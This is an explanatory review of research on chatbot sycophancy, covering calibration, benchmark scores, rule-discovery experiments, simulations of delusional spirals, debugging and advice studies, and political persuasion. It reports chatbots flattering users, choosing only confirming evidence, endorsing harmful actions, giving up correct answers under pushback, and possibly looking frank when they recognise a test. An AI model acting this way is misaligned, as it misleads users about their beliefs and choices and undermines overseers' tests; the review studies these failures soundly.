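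The cure is to base a model's reward on its stated confidence as well as the outcome, as Brier proposed for weather forecasters. Several training methods now do this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that five such methods produced better calibration, without reducing accuracy, when researchers first trained the model on examples of sensible confidence. This works for questions with known answers, but nobody can compute a Brier score for advice on whether to leave a job.

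Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models gave an answer a higher confidence rating when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. A model can be overconfident when asked for a rating and still defer to a user who objects, because only the objection puts social pressure on it. The older assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested sometimes abandoned correct answers after a user said "I don't think that's right", even when they had rated their confidence in those answers as high.

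### Testing for flattery in 2026

Developers now have written rules against sycophancy and tests for it. OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage it, but the April update shows that a rule achieves little if no test enforces it. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o. The main version of its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 5.2, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 4.

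Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rates may be higher on these two subjects because an assistant can rarely prove the user wrong about them.

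Automated judges like this one can also grade answers during training, so their instructions can affect how the trained model behaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model once with judges told to emphasise these values and once with judges told to play them down. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the first kind of judge. Values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

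Training against sycophancy can go too far. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the developer's published report on the model's tests) describes sycophancy as markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A chatbot that objects to everything would score very well on a test that counts only unwarranted agreement.

A hypothetical example shows what such a score can hide. A user's opinions on yes-or-no questions are right 70% of the time. The user keeps each opinion if the chatbot agrees and switches if it disagrees.

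| | Before | After training against agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the user is wrong | 40% | 20% |
| Agrees when the user is right | 90% | 70% |
| Chance the user is right when it agrees | 84% | 89% |
| Chance the user is right when it disagrees | 28% | 47% |
| How often the user ends up right | 81% | 73% |

Although sycophancy has halved and the chatbot's agreement is more informative than before, its disagreement has become almost uninformative, and the user makes worse decisions. A useful test must therefore also count unwarranted objections, which requires knowing when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that records both the merit of the user's claim and the strength of the response. It matched human judgements on about 92% of examples, but its main measure counts only inappropriate agreement.

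Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks cases in which the model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded, and cautions that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. The caution covers alignment tests in general, but it is quite relevant to sycophancy, since a chatbot that had learned to please its graders would try to look frank in a test of frankness. Studying ordinary conversations, as Anthropic did, makes this less likely, but only the company can check the results because the conversations are private.

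## Chatbots that supply confirming evidence: the number-rule experiment

A chatbot can make someone more confident in a wrong idea just by picking examples that fit it, without praising the person or saying anything false. A puzzle from 1960 shows how persuasive such examples are, even when people pick them for themselves.

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to find it. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. A student might guess "numbers rising by two", try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and try another set of the same kind. But the rule was only that the numbers increase, so 1, 2, 50 would have fitted too.

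Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it about half the time. Later studies found the puzzle just as hard. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that only about 20% of people solve it at the first attempt.

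Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call the students' approach a positive test strategy, which means mostly trying cases where you expect the answer to be yes. Klayman and Ha think this is usually a good habit. It fails in Wason's puzzle because any three numbers that fit the typical guess also fit the true rule. If the rule had been "three even numbers", a student who guessed "rising by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and discovered the mistake.

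### When the chatbot picks the examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider what happens when a chatbot chooses the examples. Their argument has four steps:

1. A user sees some evidence and forms a guess.
2. She tells the chatbot her guess. It replies with an example drawn from the cases that fit the guess, when it should have drawn one from the world.
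3. She treats the example as independent evidence. Such an example is more likely to turn up if her guess is right, so she becomes surer.
4. She repeats her guess, now with more confidence, and gets another example that fits.

This can happen even to an unbiased user who reasons correctly, because she starts from a false belief about the chatbot.

Suppose only two rules are possible. Rule A, "even numbers rising by two", allows 10 triples. Rule B, "any even numbers", allows 100, including those 10, and is the true rule. A user is 60% sure of A, so her odds are 3 to 2 in its favour. She tells the chatbot this, and it shows her a triple that fits A. Any particular triple that fits A has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if A is true and a 1 in 100 chance if B is true, so seeing it multiplies her odds by 10, to 30 to 2, and makes her about 94% sure. A second triple raises the odds to 300 to 2, and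 she is then over 99% sure of A, although B is true.

An unbiased chatbot would pick from all 100 triples that B allows. Ninety of them don't fit A, so a single example would refute A 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the example would fit A and mislead her as badly as the biased chatbot did.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that biased examples do not change the average belief of a group of users. The proof assumes that each user's chance of stating a rule equals their confidence in it. Of 100 users who are all 60% sure of A, 60 would state A and 40 would state B. The biased chatbot shows each of the first 60 a triple that fits A and each of the other 40 a triple that fits B. Four of those 40 triples also fit A.

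| Where the chatbot's example comes from | Users who become 94% sure of A | Users who learn that A is wrong | Average belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own guess | 64 | 36 | 60% |
| The true rule | 10 | 90 | 9% |

After using the biased chatbot, almost two thirds of users are nearly certain of something false, and the group as a whole is no closer to the truth.

The assumption in the proof probably makes the chatbot look better than it is. People who are asked for their best guess tend to give the one they think most likely. If all 100 users did that, all of them would say A and all would become 94% sure of it, so the average would move away from the truth. (A user who knew where the triples came from would ignore them and stay at 60%.)

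### Testing it on 557 people

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of the puzzle with the rule "all three numbers must be even". Everyone began with 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them a new triple, and they guessed and rated again. There were three rounds in all, so each person saw only two triples from the chatbot. Unlike Wason's students, participants could not propose their own triples.

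The chatbot's instructions differed between groups. In the three groups where they covered the choice of triples, every triple was supposed to fit the true rule. The table compares four of the groups.

| Triples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
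| Default chatbot, free to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to validate people's thinking enthusiastically but not which triples to show, and 11.8% of the group found the rule. Praise therefore didn't seem to make people less likely to find the rule than they were with the default chatbot. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes separate research with similar results, in which one-sided facts were the main reason people became more certain, while validation mainly made them enjoy the conversation more.

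The changes in confidence also give a rough idea of calibration. The random group's average confidence fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at least that high. Everyone had seen only 2, 4, 6 at that stage, so the other groups presumably started about as high. If so, people with the default chatbot ended more than 60% confident on average, although only 5.9% of them were right. The random group ended at 43% or below, with 29.5% right. Most people in that group still hadn't found the rule, but they had reason to suspect that they hadn't.

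Confirming examples raised confidence much less than in the worked example, where two triples took the user from 60% to over 99%. Real people can think of more than two rules, and they may learn more cautiously than the theory assumes.

### How far to trust the result

More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming triples. If confused people were the most likely to leave, the random group's 29.5% success rate is too high. But even if a fifth of the group had left without a final answer, and none of them would have found the rule, the success rate would still have been about 24%, four times that of the default group.

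Batista and Griffiths predicted in advance that people would find the rule less often with confirming triples than with contradicting ones. The results did not clearly support this, since the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance. People using the default chatbot did find the rule less often than those given contradicting triples, though the difference was only just significant. The difference between the default chatbot and random triples is far stronger statistically, but it came from an exploratory analysis.

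The contradicting triples may not have been very informative. For someone who guessed "rising by two", the chatbot might show 2, 8, 14, which refutes the guess but fits "rising by equal steps", which is also wrong. The random triples probably ruled out many wrong guesses at once, because three different numbers in random order are increasing only one time in six. If this is right, a chatbot that picks evidence to contradict the user's guess is a poor substitute for one that picks evidence without regard to the guess.

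Batista and Griffiths also found no difference between the default chatbot and the one told to confirm guesses, but their conclusion that the two were equivalent is less safe. For discovering the rule, they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the default group's success rate.

The default chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples of it, rather than trying to please the user. Batista and Griffiths offer this as one of several explanations, alongside preference training. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) adds the theoretical explanation that if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, the model's best answers will shift towards what users already believe.

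Finally, the puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. People hold political or medical beliefs more firmly, which could make those beliefs harder to shift, but they also discuss them with chatbots for much longer.

### A hundred rounds instead of three

Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of something outlandish, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. A support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. ("Bayesians" are people who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.)

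In the simulation, a user is trying to work out which of two answers is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts out thinking each is equally likely. In each round she voices an opinion, picking each answer with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true answer, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced. In the first version of the model, the sycophantic chatbot can also invent a fact. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial.

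Each reply multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Since 1.5¹² is about 130, she becomes 99% sure of the false answer once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that she ever reaches that point is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became 99% sure of the false answer. The share was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it kept rising as sycophancy increased. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the false answer. Their final belief depended on the opinion they happened to voice first. The average belief was still 50%, which fits Batista and Griffiths' proof.

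Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem. With two facts to choose from, at least one supports the false answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who keeps voicing the false answer will therefore hear a true fact supporting it in 64% of replies, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. If every reply is sycophantic but true, these settings imply that about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of the false answer.

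Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and allowed for it went wrong much less often, but at many levels of sycophancy they still went wrong more often than users of an impartial chatbot.

### What the simulation leaves out

Chandra and colleagues argue that if ideal reasoners are vulnerable, it should be no surprise that real people are too. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the victims for lazy thinking. But they go too far when they describe the ideal user as an upper limit on how robust people can be. A stubborn person who ignores everything a chatbot says is less rational than the ideal user but can't be misled by it.

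The simulated user also has no other source of information. If someone always voices the false opinion to a sycophantic but truthful chatbot, each reply moves her an average of 0.28 steps towards the falsehood (0.64 − 0.36), where a step changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. An impartial fact from a newspaper or a friend moves her an average of 0.2 steps back (0.6 − 0.4). Two such facts for every reply would be enough to correct her belief eventually. The people most at risk are therefore those who talk to a chatbot often and to other people rarely.

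Real chatbots may be worse than the simulated one in other ways. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a paper on how such beliefs spread through social networks, describes a model by Gallacher in which sycophancy grows with the user's satisfaction, and reports that this speeds up the spiral. The simulated chatbot also responds only to the user's latest opinion, whereas real ones respond to the whole conversation, including their own earlier replies.

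That memory seems to matter. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages exchanged between chatbots and 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using them. An automatic classifier labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. Users' endorsements had a strong effect on the chatbots that faded within a turn or so. The chatbots' endorsements had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones.

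A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other predicted the messages better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. This is evidence for a feedback loop, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions, because something outside the conversation, such as a run of sleepless nights, could have affected the user's messages over time. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often such conversations go wrong.

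*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that the chatbots in such conversations also ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs.

### Novices fixing broken code

Sycophancy can also spoil practical work, where people can see whether the advice is helping. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates with some knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs that made poor predictions. Each program had four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with a chatbot's help.

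Every student used one chatbot for the first program and another for the second, and the order of the chatbots varied between students. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions. One had instructions to be sycophantic, while the other had no such instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions.

| | Sycophantic chatbot | Other chatbot |
|---|---|---|
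| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Interactions in which students followed unhelpful advice | 47.4% | 3% |

Students showed no statistically significant improvement with the sycophantic chatbot. They relied on the two chatbots about equally and brought similar misconceptions to both, so the difference came from the chatbots' responses. One student asked about a problem that didn't exist, received irrelevant code, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run.

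Bo and colleagues also had students rate 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after using each chatbot. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how many statements students rated on the correct side of zero, but it did affect how strongly they held their beliefs. With the corrective chatbot, they became surer of what was true and less inclined to believe what was false, while with the sycophantic one, their wrong beliefs barely changed. The effect was smaller among students who often used chatbots.

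Only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to agreement, and students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought he or she had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because of asking uninformed questions. The students did sense that they had improved the program more with the other chatbot, which is unsurprising because they could measure the program's performance whenever they liked, but they generally didn't attribute the difference to the chatbot's agreeableness.

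The effect would probably be a different size in ordinary use. The list of misconceptions came from a model that had been given the solutions, so the corrective chatbot had information that a normal assistant would lack. No students worked without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no help. Results also varied greatly between students, as expected with 24 beginners and 15 minutes.

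Training users may help a little. In *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tested lessons in how chatbots work and how to question them. The lessons improved the chatbot's advice because it copied fewer of the users' mistakes, but some still got through.

A simpler precaution for users who want independent advice is to ask for it before stating their own theory, because a chatbot can't draw its examples from a guess it hasn't seen. In pilot tests for the debugging experiment, Bo and colleagues found that the two chatbots behaved much alike when people asked open questions, such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", so they encouraged students to state their theories first.

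## Chatbots consulted about personal quarrels and politics

The students repairing broken programs could run the code to see whether a chatbot's advice had worked, but someone who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to leave her sister out of a party can't check the answer that way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of American singles under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Their own research, published in *Science*, tested how chatbots answer such questions and how the answers affect people.

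### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Most of the human answers were top-voted replies on Reddit, and a few came from professional advice columnists. The researchers put the same requests to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4o then labelled whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do, explicitly disapproved of it, or did neither.

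The best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. According to counts in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people endorsed 39% of actions and chatbots endorsed 87% on average, with rates from 77% to 94%. The gap in these counts is 48 points, so chatbots endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. A 49% relative increase would have put chatbots at about 58%. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reported the result as "twice as likely", which is closer.

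However, these rates cover only the answers that took a clear stand, fewer than a third of the total. The table, calculated from the same counts, covers all the answers.

| | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 68% | 72% |
| Endorsement rate, clear answers only | 39% | 87% |

Across all answers, the gap in endorsement shrinks from 48 points to 13, and two of the models endorsed actions about as often as people did. The gap in disapproval is larger, with people objecting to about one action in five and chatbots to about one in thirty. Some of this may come from the use of Reddit, where the top-voted reply could easily be blunter than anything a friend would say.

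Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 6,560 sentences in which Reddit users mentioned doing or planning something questionable, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. When the models gave a clear answer, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 22% to 71% between models. Two research assistants checked a sample of the sentences. One thought that 85% described actions that would be harmful to endorse, and the other thought 97% did, although some sentences give too little detail to judge, such as "She begged me to tell her who it was, and so I did."

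### When no fact settles who is right

A third test used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers say who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts in which the top comment blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster 51% of the time.

People scored zero only because the researchers chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster. A random reader would presumably have sided with some of these posters too. The models had to pick one of the forum's two verdicts, so random guessing would have done about as well as they did. To tell whether the models could distinguish guilty posters from innocent ones, we would also need to know how often they cleared posters whom the forum had cleared.

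A deeper problem with using the forum as the standard is that its verdict is the opinion of mostly American strangers who have heard one side of the story. It can't settle who was right in a quarrel the way a rain gauge settles whether it rained. Cheng and colleagues got similar results using the judgements of paid online workers, so the finding doesn't depend on the tastes of one forum. But two groups can share a prejudice, so a chatbot that disagrees with both isn't necessarily flattering the user.

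Giving a model the same quarrel from each side in turn can test for approval-seeking without anyone having to know who was right. *When the market asks no price* cites the ELEPHANT benchmark, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. A model that clears both parties that often is probably responding to who is asking, although sometimes neither party did anything wrong.

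### After talking to a chatbot about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had blamed the poster. In one story, a man at his brother's house tells his parents that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either took the man's side or criticised him. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

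The table shows the difference, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who got a flattering response and people who got a critical one.

| | First story experiment | Second story experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The measure of making amends combined apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

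The effects were smaller for people's own quarrels, where they presumably already had firmer opinions. People's average belief that they were right works out at about 4.2 with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the flattering one. Their average willingness to make amends works out at about 4.9 and 4.4 respectively, so even the flattered group's average was on the willing side of the midpoint.

People also rated the flattering responses 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the source more, for both its competence and its integrity. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

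In the story experiments, a warm, friendly style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that the reply came from a human had no significant effect either, although they trusted the supposed human more than the AI and rated the same reply higher. As with the financial videos that Schoar and Sun tested, people's opinion of an adviser was a poor guide to how much the adviser influenced them.

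### Was it the flattery or the criticism?

The live chat compared two chatbots that were equally biased in opposite directions. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The one-point difference in how right people felt could therefore mean that the first chatbot made people feel more right, that the second made them feel less right, or both.

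Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot. They found that people often took "neutral" responses as approval. They also had no group that went without AI.

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove any leftover approval from its answers. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either this chatbot or a flattering one. Flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

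This suggests that some of the difference in the Science experiments came from the critic, but doesn't prove this, because the studies measured different outcomes. Someone can feel more in the right and less inclined to apologise without blaming the other person more.

When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the conversations from the live chat without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering chatbot's than to the critical one's. Someone who took a quarrel to an ordinary chatbot in 2025 would probably have got a response similar to the flattering chatbot's.

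### Gun control, abortion and immigration

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people in total. In the first, which PsyPost describes, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4o and rated both again. The researchers told the chatbot to validate one group's opinions and to question another's, and gave it no such instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats.

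The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini.

Talking to the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbots, and after talking to them rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

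These effects came from chatbots explicitly instructed to flatter. According to a digest by Particle.news, people who used the validating chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their views than people who used the unmodified chatbot or were in the control group. If so, the result differs from the number puzzle, where the default chatbot did as much harm as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. One possible reason is that developers take particular care over politics, where a topic like gun control more obviously calls for balance than a number puzzle does.

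In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts supporting one side, while others only validated or disagreed. Comparing them showed that people enjoyed the chatbots mainly because of validation but changed their attitudes mainly because of one-sided facts, which fits the model by Batista and Griffiths. Removing every compliment could therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it much less influential.

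### Noticing the bias

People in the political experiments saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. If you think your view of immigration is correct, a source that shares it will seem accurate. This makes the feeling that a source is biased nearly useless as a warning, since the feeling is weakest when the source agrees with you.

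Cheng and colleagues found that only 7% of participants' written comments in the quarrel experiments described the flattering chatbot as objective or unbiased, although they also say that participants often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". The figure for the critical chatbot was 8%, so people at least didn't treat flattery as more objective than criticism. In the second story experiment, participants who saw their adviser as objective were more strongly affected by flattery.

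People can also recognise flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of another chatbot about 95% of the time. Someone may therefore notice that a chatbot is flattering them and still think it has judged the issue fairly.

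### Chatbots that disagree

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that opposed those opinions than after talking to the other chatbots. However, they trusted the opposing chatbot less and thought it communicated worse.

A chatbot's tone may reduce the penalty. *Designed to Agree*, a newsletter article, describes two experiments in which chatbots challenged 1,035 American adults on their deeply held political positions. One chatbot was blunt, another hedged and acknowledged the participant's view, and a third also asked questions and paraphrased the participant's words. People who talked to the third chatbot ended up with less extreme opinions and less hostility towards the other side, and were more willing to discuss their disagreements with others.

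People can miss an objection when it is phrased politely, however. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied whether a chatbot agreed with people and whether it belonged to their political side. Most people correctly reported whether it had agreed with them, but accuracy was lowest when a chatbot from their own side disagreed. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone hid the disagreement. The main results held among only the people who had noticed.

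Less extreme opinions are not necessarily better. Someone with an extreme view may be right, and a chatbot told to disagree will push her away from it anyway. Ordinary chatbots may also already do more good than harm in politics. Semafor reports that the Financial Times' data editor thinks AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. That could be true even if the same chatbot flatters people about their quarrels.

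### Three weeks of agreement

One conversation may not matter much, because people usually go on to talk to friends who will correct them. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

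The flattering chatbot made people feel better after each conversation than the neutral and challenging ones did. Its users also felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. But the flattering chatbot did not improve general wellbeing more than the others did.

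People with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time. The flattered group spent no less time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends seem worse in comparison with such an understanding chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the chatbot. In the flattered group, the gap was only 0.13, and people with a smaller gap were less satisfied. That correlation is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison between groups, because a person who has had a bad fortnight with friends will report feeling both misunderstood and dissatisfied, whatever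 the chatbot did.

A shorter experiment supports the general idea. After a single conversation with the flattering chatbot, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and they felt less need to discuss it further. If flattery makes people less likely to ask anyone else, bad advice is less likely to be corrected. But the experiment didn't measure whether people later talked to a friend or relative about the problem.

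People who used the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, but they were more certain than those who used the challenging one. One would expect this pattern if challenge lowers certainty and flattery has about the same effect as a bland answer. In another of the experiments, though, people said the flattering chatbot gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral one did.

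### Which chatbot people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

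Many users therefore knew roughly what they were getting. They wanted company as much as advice, which is reasonable after a bad day. But developers can't tell from a thumbs-up or a return visit which of the two a user wanted. OpenAI's plan to let users choose among personalities would give them more control, and this evidence suggests many would use it to get more agreement.

Three short exchanges with each chatbot provide little evidence about the effects of longer use. People might tire of constant approval after a month, or come to value a chatbot that had once talked them out of a bad decision.

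Hall and Hart (2026) distinguished enjoying a conversation from feeling that one has learned from it. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the experiment, reports that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or an unmodified popular model. Those with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

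Hall and Hart's participants felt they had learned more from the chatbot that challenged them more, whereas the Harvard physics students felt they had learned *less* from the class that made them struggle. Perhaps an objection feels like new information and being stuck on a physics problem does not. The physics students took a test, but nobody can say whether Hall and Hart's participants learned anything true about their relationships. Longer messages are ambiguous too, since people may write more simply to defend themselves against an objection.

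### Does being surer mean being worse calibrated?

Greater certainty is overconfidence only if it exceeds accuracy. Rathje and colleagues use "overconfidence" in their title, but their participants rated how certain they were of an attitude, such as support for gun control, which can't come true as a forecast can. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated how right they had been in a quarrel, and in the live chat nobody knew how right they actually were.

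Even when there is a correct answer, making people surer can improve their calibration. Suppose that everyone in a group says they are right with probability c, and that a share a of them actually are. By the same formula as for rain forecasts, the group's average Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (c − a)².

If a chatbot raises everyone's confidence from c to d without changing any answers, only the second part of the score changes. The score gets worse if a, the share of the group who are right, is below the midpoint of c and d, because d is then further from a than c was. For example, raising confidence from 60% to 70% worsens the score only if fewer than 65% of the group are right.

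The table gives Brier scores for three such groups, all starting at 60%. In the last column, a more discerning chatbot makes people who are right ten points surer and people who are wrong ten points less sure.

| Share who are right | At the start | Everyone ten points surer | After the discerning chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 65% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

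Flattery helps the people in the last row, who were too modest. But the discerning chatbot does better in every row, because people who talk to it end up more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A chatbot that criticises everyone has the same fault as one that flatters everyone, since its response doesn't depend on whether the person is right.

To show that flattery harms calibration, researchers would have to ask people for probabilities about checkable claims before and after the conversation. In politics, these could be factual claims behind an opinion, such as whether gun deaths fell in a state after it changed its law. The researchers could then compare stated confidence with accuracy in each group, as in a reliability table for rain forecasts.

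Quarrels are harder, but they also involve predictions. A user could estimate the chance that her sister will accept an apology, or that they will be on speaking terms in three months. She could also guess what share of strangers would blame her after reading both sisters' accounts. Online verdicts would be much less objectionable for checking that guess, because she would be predicting what people think, without anyone having to assume they are right.

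The self-ratings come closest to showing miscalibration directly. If everyone in a population says what percentage of the others they outrank in intelligence, the average answer should be about 50%. People usually place themselves too high on desirable traits, which Moore and Healy call overplacement, so anything that raises the average further makes the group as a whole less accurate. Rathje and colleagues found that validating chatbots increased overplacement.

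Flattery's effect on how people rate themselves may not last, or it may depend on the subject. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants whose chatbot flattered them about their personal lives for three weeks rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than participants with a neutral chatbot did. They rated themselves slightly higher against people in their own lives, but that difference could be due to chance.

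## Two tests of whether flattering AI advice does harm and whether users want it

An experiment needs a group that makes the same decisions alone to show whether a chatbot's flattery leaves people worse off than no advice would. Many experiments on sycophancy lack such a group. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included one in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found that a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from the choices they had been leaning towards.

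### Thirty decisions

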